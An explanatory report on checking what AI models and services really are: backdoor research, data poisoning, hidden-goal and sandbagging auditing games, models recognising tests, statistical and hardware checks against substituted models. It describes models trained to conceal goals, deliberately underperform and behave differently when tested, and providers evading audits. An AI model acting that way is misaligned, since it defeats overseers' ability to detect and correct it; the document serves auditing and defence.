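Exact reproducibility allows a stricter method, because the verifier no longer needs any tolerance. Gensyn's *Verde* (2025) describes a system for checking work done by untrusted computers. Several computers do the same training, and if their final hashes agree, the customer accepts the result. If two disagree, a referee compares their hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the disagreement must have started, and so on. For a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's, the referee finds the first disputed step after at most 17 comparisons. The referee then narrows the dispute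 to a single calculation and repeats only that one. This works as long as at least one computer is honest, but the customer has to pay for the training at least twice.

All of these methods require the developer to show the training data to the checker. Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which could let a developer prove that it ran a particular program on particular data without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so researchers have mostly demonstrated these proofs on small models.

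## Does access to the weights show how a model will behave?

Even if an AI company publishes its model's weights, and auditors replay the training run and confirm where the weights came from, users still don't know what the model will do. Experts can read Signal's source code and prove things about it. Anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model too, but its weights are a file of numbers, from which an inspector can learn much less than from a program's source code.

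### Why weights are harder to read than code

After engineers discovered Heartbleed, they could point to the place where OpenSSL's code failed to check a length, and fix it. A language model has no line of code that makes it refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. Its refusals result from billions of multiplications and additions, and many of the same weights also help it write recipes and correct French.

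Researchers therefore look for patterns in a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. They may notice that one combination of these numbers is large whenever the text is about chemistry, and label it "chemistry". But the label is a guess based on the examples they looked at, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label that fits well may fail when the data change. A misleading variable name in Signal's code does less harm, because a reader can check what the program does with the variable.

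It's also unclear what to prove about a model, because nobody has defined a safe answer as exactly as cryptographers have defined secrecy. For example, a rule against helping poisoners would have to deal with a murderer and a worried parent who ask the same question about berries.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Some hidden behaviours may be practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The bank tests the program on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

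The researchers studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". They proved two results, both of which assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time:

- An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that stays hidden from people who can only submit inputs and see the answers. These testers can't find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof doesn't cover testers who can examine the weights.
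- For two simple kinds of model, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. One kind uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights.

The result about weights doesn't apply to chatbots, which run on much larger networks with many trained layers. But if its assumptions hold, it rules out any efficient method for finding every backdoor in every kind of model.

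The result about weights also shows that replaying a training run can miss tampering. In that proof, the attacker uses the agreed training program and data, and rigs only the random numbers used in training. An auditor who replayed the run with those numbers would get identical weights and report a match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

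Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that defenders can reconstruct a backdoor if the attacker planted it only by adding training examples that show the model when to misbehave. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

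This should help investigators who have already collected examples of an attack. It helps much less before anyone suspects an attack, because an auditor with only the weights has no such examples. It also doesn't apply to attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or rig the random numbers.

### How few documents it takes

Attackers may need little access to the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data.

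Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text was enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The planted behaviour was very narrow, though. The models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, the researchers made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They also poisoned a later stage of a chatbot's training so that it complied with harmful requests after a trigger. None of this shows that 250 documents could give a commercial model a complicated secret goal, or that a backdoor would survive all the training a company does before release.

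Checking the data by hand seems very unlikely to reveal a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose 250 of the 332 million documents in the collection Gensyn used for Open-1B were poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one. A program that searched for gibberish would do far better, but the auditor would first have to know to look for gibberish.

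### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers can measure auditors' skill by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. Their model's hidden goal involved reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a fondness for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on samples of the training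 data, and that the team without them failed.

The game is therefore weak evidence for what auditors can learn from weights alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even "white-box" access covers a model's weights, activations and design but not its training data.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents relied on searching the training data and on tools for reading activations.

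Researchers tried three newer approaches in 2026:

- *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The best tool had another AI model write the beginnings of many texts for the suspect model to continue.
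- Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviours. They then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models it had not encountered in training. This requires the weights.
- Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt version is to the original, the better the description scores. They tried this on the model from the 2025 game without using its training data, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the success rates.

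| Test | What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| | Chat and the best text-based tool | 58.0% |
| 56 models, Shenoy and colleagues | Chat and the best text-based tool | 53% |
| | Chat and the best older tool that uses activations | 44% |
| | Chat and the introspection add-on | 59% |
| Model from the 2025 game, Anthropic | Other tools, including some that read activations | Under 3% |
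| | Descriptions of activations | 12–15% |

Access to the weights clearly helped with the model from the 2025 game, though the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. For the 56 models, the benefit is doubtful. The introspection add-on beat the best text-based tool by six points in one comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues got almost the same result without looking inside the models. Their text-based tools need more access to the model than a normal chat window gives. Anyone with the weights has that access, but a company could also offer it without publishing the weights.

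Success also depended on how thoroughly the researchers had trained a model to hide its behaviour. In the hardest group of *AuditBench* models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The add-on's results were just as uneven. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of the 52 planted habits but never the goal behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the add-on with eight other models, and the rate at which it reported the hidden behaviour ranged from zero to 100%.

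Auditors can also wrongly conclude that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team from the AI Security Institute and other organisations examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming, and had to identify which ones. At first the auditors could question the models and read their activations, and they judged only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. When they could also train the models, they judged two correctly.

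But training on a single correct worked example did restore both cheating models to their full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors couldn't use it to tell which models had cheated. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it cheated, though, because the developer can train it a little and measure what it can do.

Audits seem to go much better when a model isn't hiding anything. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones.

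All these tests use models that researchers altered on purpose, and how they altered them can affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 such models from an earlier project and found that a simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. An auditor's success rate on test models that lost general knowledge may therefore be a poor predictor of success on a normal commercial model, which might be easier or harder to audit.

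### Can auditors trust what they read in the activations?

Easy-to-read descriptions of a model's activations can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions they generated often got the general theme right and the details wrong. A description might name a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

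A good score doesn't guarantee a true description either. In a simplified experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two halves of such a system developed private codes. The first half wrote a false description, and the second half used its wording to rebuild the activation accurately.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the autoencoders' descriptions of a model's activations more accurate by having another AI model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. But they also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no more useful than a plain transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This weakens the case for using the weights to predict what a model will do in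 a new situation.

The tools are more convincing as a source of leads. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The tools' descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly classified the user as a native speaker of that language. Following this lead, researchers found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Those examples make the explanation credible, and researchers could not have found them with the weights alone.

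### What open weights allow

Open weights still let outsiders do a lot that they can't do with a closed service. They can record the file's hash and check that a later test uses the same model. The developer can't quietly replace the outsiders' copy after a bad result. Outsiders can also study the model's activations and train it further, as the auditors did with the cheating models.

Publishing a model lets other people repeat the work and criticise it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the 2025 game on top of an open-weight model and published it with its training data. Simple methods of questioning the model failed on their version, although the original researchers had some success with them. Because other researchers had published their test models, Wang and colleagues could show that some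 were unreliable.

People can also run an open-weight model on their own machines. A hospital that does this knows which weights it is using and doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. It can compare file hashes to check that it has the same model outsiders tested, rather than taking an operator's word for it. But the developer can't fix a dangerous flaw in copies that people have already downloaded.

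### Why the deployed system may behave differently

Results from testing the bare weights may not apply to the chatbot people use, because the company adds a system prompt, filters and tools. In *AuditBench*, researchers trained some models on documents about the odd behaviour of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the models showed that behaviour when the system prompt identified them as PRISM-4. An auditor who tested the same weights with a different name in the prompt might have found nothing unusual.

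*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that filters can hide what the underlying model is capable of. Someone who tests only the public chatbot may underestimate the danger if a user gets round the filters, while someone who tests only the weights may see harmful answers that ordinary users never receive. Tools can make a system more dangerous than the model alone. A model without tools can only write a command to delete files, but one connected to a computer can run it.

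Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic used its descriptions of activations to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified a situation as a test. It found them in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a popular programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The descriptions can be wrong, but the large difference suggests that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than it appears.

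Real use also exposes problems that testers didn't think of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. To test the system people actually use, outsiders need the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights, and some assurance that the company's servers run that combination.

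## Can a user tell which model is answering?

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without permission on 14 May. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could read them and comment on every change. The prompts it posted that week included those for the ordinary chatbot and the version that answers posts on X.

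That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code change that had fed the bot outdated instructions for 16 hours, including a sentence telling it not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts published on GitHub, so even someone who had read every version would not have seen it.

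Users couldn't have found this out by checking, because a chatbot's system prompt is normally hidden. Users can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, and in February 2025 doing so exposed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. But a chatbot may refuse, make something up, or recite text the company prepared for such questions.

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't work much better. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several open-weight models with such questions. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about details such as their size. A one-line system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's Llama often made it give the wrong name.

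### Comparing a service's answers with the real model's

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Llama. They all claim to run the same public weights, but a company could save money by secretly using a smaller model or by storing each weight in fewer bits. The second method, called quantisation, slightly changes the model's answers.

Because the weights are public, an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the service's. One answer proves little, since a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to do this:

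1. The auditor sends the service 25 prompts, such as the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, about ten times each.
2. The auditor collects the same number of answers from the genuine weights.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then calculates how far apart the two collections are:

   distance = (average match between two genuine answers) + (average match between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between a genuine answer and one of the service's)

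4. The program shuffles all the answers, splits them into two random groups and calculates the distance again. It repeats this many times to learn how large a distance chance alone produces. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the genuine model.

Suppose two genuine answers match at 80 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a genuine answer and a service answer match at only 70. The distance is 80 + 80 − 2 × 70 = 20. If both collections came from the same model, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and the distance would be close to zero.

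In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and the outputs of its version of one small Llama model were about as far from the genuine model's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any changes that could affect the answers. One of the two, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded it. The researchers disclosed this connection and shared no results with the company before publication.

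The test can't show why a service differs. A service could fail because of a cheaper model, a quantised one, a software bug or an undisclosed setting. The test also misses some changes. In trials with known changes, mostly quantisation and watermarking, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

### Providers who try not to get caught

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues randomly mixed answers from a quantised model into genuine ones and repeated the test. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test wrongly flagged honest services, so the result was of no use to an auditor.

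Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those. Some services report the probability the model gave each word, which is stronger evidence for auditors than the text alone, but a provider can stop reporting it.

An auditor can still detect partial substitution if it collects enough answers. Suppose a provider uses a different model for 5% of its answers, and the auditor can recognise a substituted answer one time in five. Each answer then has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance of exposing the provider. If the auditor never mistakes a genuine answer for a substitute, the chance of catching the provider with *n* answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 answers and 95% for about 300.

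False alarms make this much harder. If the auditor also mistakes 2% of genuine answers for substitutes, 300 answers from an honest service will include about six suspicious ones, and 300 from the cheating service about nine. A difference of three could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need a little over 3,000 answers to catch the cheating service 95% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest one only 5% of the time.

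*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed to be harder for the service to recognise. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary questions, once each, and uses the genuine weights to generate 100 answers to every question. The auditor then scores each answer by how unlikely the genuine model is to produce its words, and ranks the service's answer among the 100 genuine ones. If the service runs the genuine model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If they land near the top or bottom too often, the service is running something different.

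This test was better than the earlier one at detecting hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers, and usually better at detecting models quantised to 4 bits. Both tests missed most models quantised to 8 bits.

### When an honest service looks dishonest

Two services can run identical weights and still give noticeably different answers. One reason is the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. An auditor who uses a temperature of 1 will get more varied answers than users of a service that sets it to 0.7. Providers may also discourage repetition or add a system prompt of their own, often without telling anyone.

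A single space can change the result of the character-matching test. Zhu and colleagues found that the test flagged one company's Mistral model every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged it 21% of the time. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five models a system prompt consisting of a single space, and the test rejected three of them as different models.

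It isn't always clear what counts as a different model. A file of quantised weights has a different hash from the original, so by the standard of Signal's reproducible builds it is a different model. But many providers openly use 8-bit weights, and customers may accept this. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes a provider may make to a model without renaming it.

Three tests published in 2026 try to allow for honest differences. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how unlikely each of 200 answers is under the genuine model. It then looks for the temperature that best explains the whole batch, on the theory that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that stay unlikely at any temperature. The paper sets the number of unlikely answers to allow by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 settings that an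 honest provider might use. The resulting limit is between five and eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. Allowing for penalties on repetition turned out to be important. Without these settings, the test would have wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers. Detection depended heavily on the substitute, as these results for a service that claims to run the model Qwen3.8-27B show:

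| Model secretly mixed in | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In the last row, detection failed almost completely, and doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. A provider that kept serving last year's model under this year's name might well go undetected.

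AgentProv, a test by Wang and colleagues, compares models by their actions instead of their words. It offers an AI agent several tools that would do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which one the agent picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a system prompt is less likely to change these preferences than to change the wording of an answer. With 20 situations and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models. When the researchers added harmless system prompts, AgentProv raised one false alarm in 15 trials (7%), compared with ten (67%) for the character-matching test and eight (53%) for the ranking test.

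Fifteen trials are not many, and another team got worse results with the same method. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, whose providers may switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off. Its version of AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default settings. Switching off reasoning changed an agent's behaviour more than quantising the model to 4 bits did, so an auditor who tolerated changes in reasoning would usually miss the quantisation.

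Their own test, CertClaim, starts from a list of six to nine configurations that the provider may use. It collects several kinds of evidence, including how an agent goes about a coding task, and compares them with the genuine model in each configuration. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. When the researchers compared honest services of one model with only its default configuration, they wrongly flagged 68.6% of the services. With the full list, they wrongly flagged 1.4%.

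If an auditor compares a service with only one configuration, collecting more data makes false alarms more likely, because the test is more likely to detect an honest difference and treat it as cheating. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of tasks, the average false alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%.

CertClaim kept false alarms within its target in all 18 settings the researchers tried. It gave a randomly chosen dishonest service a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one about 99% of the time. It did worst on models made by blending the genuine weights with those of an earlier version.

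### Does everyone get the same model?

An auditor's results apply only to the answers the auditor receives, so a provider that recognises an audit can serve the genuine model to the auditor and a cheaper one to everyone else. Lu and colleagues gave a simple program ten leaked examples of their audits, and the program then recognised at least 99.6% of later audits that used invented coding tasks. When they took the tasks from real software projects whose developers also used the service, the program recognised at most 1.1% of the audits.

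Even when auditors use realistic tasks, the provider knows which account sent each request and who pays for it. Auditors could expose widespread cheating by using ordinary accounts or asking many customers to contribute a few answers each. But as with an altered copy of Signal, this wouldn't help a person whom the provider had singled out for a different model or system prompt.

### Recomputing the answers

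If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers by running the same calculation again. The results rarely match exactly, because different computers round numbers slightly differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to services that ran open-weight models, with the random choice of words switched off, and never got exactly the same answers as on their own machine. The auditor therefore needs a way to tell harmless rounding differences from the use of a different model.

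*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's activations to check which model produced an answer. At regular intervals, the provider saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, because rounding affects large values least. This record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of the answer. The auditor runs the question and answer through the genuine model, recomputes the same activations and accepts small differences.

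Checking an answer is much faster than generating it, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of strangers' computers and used this method to check their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The project could also check just a random sample of the work. The strangers didn't know which parts would be checked and lost their reward if they were caught cheating, so they had a reason to be honest throughout.

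In their experiments, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that the method misses smaller changes such as quantisation. They also point out that the method doesn't check how the provider chose the words. A provider could produce an answer some other way, then run it through the genuine model and save valid numbers.

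Token-DiFR also checks the choice of words. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers depend only on a starting value called the seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the choice and should nearly always get the same token.

When the tokens differ, the auditor measures the gap between their totals. Suppose the auditor's highest total is 7.42, for "Paris", but the provider's answer has "France", with a total of 7.41. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the provider's token had a total of 4.10, the gap would be 3.32, and a different model or setting would be a much more likely explanation. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens.

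More than 98% of tokens matched in the researchers' tests, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the genuine one almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the auditor and provider used different types of GPU. For example, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0 on one model.

Honest companies could use such checks too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely words, so some people who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Users weren't getting the system the company meant to give them, even though nobody had swapped the model.

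For open-weight models, users can already run a simpler version of this check without the provider's help. They ask for answers at a temperature of zero, which removes the random choice, and replay them on a trusted copy of the model. To check other people's answers, an auditor would also have to see their questions, which may be private.

### When the owner is the only source

All these methods require something trustworthy to compare the service with:

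| Method | What the auditor needs | Can it check a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Character matching (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from a trusted copy | Only when somebody else resells it |
| Ranking (Zhu and colleagues) and surprise scores (Mei and colleagues) | The weights | No |
| Tool choices (Wang and colleagues) and allowed configurations (Lu and colleagues) | A trusted copy or the owner's own service | Only when somebody else resells it |
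| Saved activations (Ong and colleagues) | The weights and the provider's help | Only if the owner shares the weights with the auditor |
| Repeated word choices (Karvonen and colleagues) | The weights, the settings and usually the seed | Only if the owner shares them with the auditor |

Resellers of closed models are worth checking. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yage Zhang and colleagues in which about 46% of 24 resold services failed an identity test. One service advertised as OpenAI's GPT-5 was running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But nine OpenAI models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own versions in the tool-choice test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that builds a fingerprint of each model's typical answers from a trusted service. The test uses these fingerprints to identify the model behind a reseller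 and estimate what share of the reseller's answers came from a substitute.

None of these tests works against the model's owner. If the reference for GPT-5 is OpenAI's own service, whatever that service runs will pass. Even a perfect match with a reseller shows only that the two services behave the same way.

Without access to the weights, outsiders can still check whether a closed service's model has changed by comparing answers collected at two different times, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The same test could compare two accounts, such as a known safety tester's and an ordinary customer's. A clear difference would be evidence that not everyone gets the same system. But it wouldn't show which account had the advertised model, and the test would find no difference if the owner had given everyone the same substitute from the start.

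An outsider could test Grok's published prompts in a similar way. xAI sells programmers access to Grok and lets them supply their own system prompt, so the outsider could enter the published one and compare the results with the public chatbot's answers. A mismatch would justify asking xAI for an explanation, but a match would prove little, because xAI runs both services.

An auditor can do more with the owner's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the short summaries of reasoning some chatbots show next to their answers. Before launch, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and secretly assigns it a set of words. A small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later check which model wrote a summary by counting those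 words, without access to the company's servers.

This check could expose an owner that switched to a cheaper model for everything. But an owner could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and still pass it. Cai and colleagues consider hardware that can verify which model it is running the most robust solution, provided companies are willing to use it.

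## What does attested hardware prove about an AI service?

Signal's app checks the contact discovery program on Signal's server before it sends a user's contacts. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and ran it until 2022, has built an AI assistant on the same idea. The assistant, Confer, launched in December 2025 and runs its models in trusted execution environments. Confer's environments are whole virtual machines (programs that behave like separate computers) whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the operator from reading it.

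Marlinspike wants to protect what people tell chatbots. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview in which he said that a chat feels like a conversation with a friend, but ends up in a company's data store and is really "a huge group chat". He said that with Confer, only the user can read the chats.

### One connection to Confer

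Marlinspike described how users can check this in a blog post on private inference in January 2026. A connection depends on five steps:

1. Confer publishes the source code for its system image, a file that contains the operating system and the programs that run on it. The build is reproducible, so anyone can make the same image.
2. The build tools hash the whole file system, block by block, into a Merkle tree, the structure Signal uses for its log of keys. They then write the head of the tree into the start-up instructions for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
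3. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the kernel and its start-up instructions. This measurement covers the other files indirectly, because a change to any of them would change the head of the tree.
4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
5. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public transparency log of Confer's releases. It also confirms that the public key belongs to the machine at the other end. Only then does it send the chat, encrypted so that nobody outside the virtual machine can read it.

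Suppose an employee adds a line to the server software that copies every chat to another computer. The altered file changes the head of the tree, which changes the measurement. If the new measurement isn't in the log, users' devices won't connect. If the employee adds it to the log, outsiders can see the unexplained release. Signal's phone apps still have no log like this.

The check is reliable only if the program that performs it is. Confer works in a web browser, and a website normally sends its code again on each visit. A dishonest operator could send one person a page that skips the check, just as somebody could send one person an altered copy of Signal. An installed app that outsiders can rebuild would be harder to tamper with.

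It's also unclear whether Confer's measurement covers the model's weights. Marlinspike's description mentions the kernel, its start-up instructions and the main file system, but not the weights. Operators often keep weights on a separate disk because the files are large. Unless the measured software checks that disk against a fixed hash, an operator can swap the model without changing the measurement. Confer's attestation is therefore good evidence about who can read a chat, but users can't rely on it to show which model writes the replies.

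### Apple and Tinfoil

Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It processes requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in Apple's public log can read it.

Apple publishes the binary image of each release, and researchers can run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. It has also offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious kind of attack. But Apple has published the source code of only some components, so outsiders can't rebuild the image and have to reverse-engineer the binary to find out what it does. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, whereas Confer's chip maker and operator are separate companies, and its users can hope the two won't conspire against them.

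The company Tinfoil sells access to open-weight models and makes sure that its attestation covers the weights. As its documentation explains, the processor can't measure the weights directly because the virtual machine loads them only after it has started. Tinfoil connects them to the measurement in stages:

- It packs the weights into a read-only disk volume and computes a Merkle tree over it.
- It writes the head of that tree into a configuration file, which also names the software that runs the model.
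- It puts the hash of the configuration file into the kernel's start-up instructions, which the processor measures.

If somebody replaces the model, the new disk doesn't match the configuration file and the virtual machine rejects it. If they change the configuration file to match, the measurement changes too. The kernel also checks each block of the weights when reading it, so nobody can swap part of the disk later.

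Tinfoil's method identifies a model more precisely than the statistical tests of AI services. Those tests could miss a switch to a model's previous version, which would have a different hash under Tinfoil's method. Because the weights are public, a customer can download them, pack them in the same way and confirm that the hash belongs to the advertised model.

A request passes through a router before it reaches a model, and the router could in principle send it to a cheaper model instead. Tinfoil therefore also runs the router in a trusted execution environment. The router's program includes the list that connects each model's name to its public release, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. The router also checks the machine that runs the model before forwarding anything to it.

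Tinfoil keeps its billing software closed. The router sends this software the number of tokens, the time, the customer's account key and the name of the model, but not the text of the conversation. Users can check this because the code that writes these billing records is public and the router's measurement covers it.

### What became of Confer's plan for Meta AI?

In March 2026, Marlinspike announced that Confer's technology would underpin Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. This would have taken his approach from a small service using open-weight models to one of the world's largest, using closed models.

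Meta has since launched several private features. In May it began offering Incognito Chat, a mode of its WhatsApp assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta says nobody else can see conversations in this mode. It runs on Muse Spark, which the German Apple news site Apfelpatient called Meta's most powerful model at the time. The launch was still under way in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. In September, Meta announced similar protection for its AI glasses.

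These features use Private Processing, a system Meta first described in April 2025, almost a year before Marlinspike's announcement. It is unclear whether Meta has added any of Confer's technology to it. In November 2026 Marlinspike was still running Confer as a separate service.

Other Meta products offer less privacy. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, pointed out that Meta can by default train its models on what people do with its new personal assistant, Muse, although users can turn this off. In September, Meta had not yet released a planned mode that would keep Muse users' data from the company.

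### How Private Processing avoids singling people out

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper the company updated in October 2026, describes a connection much like Confer's. The phone checks a signed statement from the processor and compares the measurement in it with a log. Cloudflare runs the log, which makes it harder for Meta to show different people different versions.

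Meta also tries to prevent attacks on a particular user. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without revealing who sent it. The phone then connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta's software picks a server without access to the user's identity.

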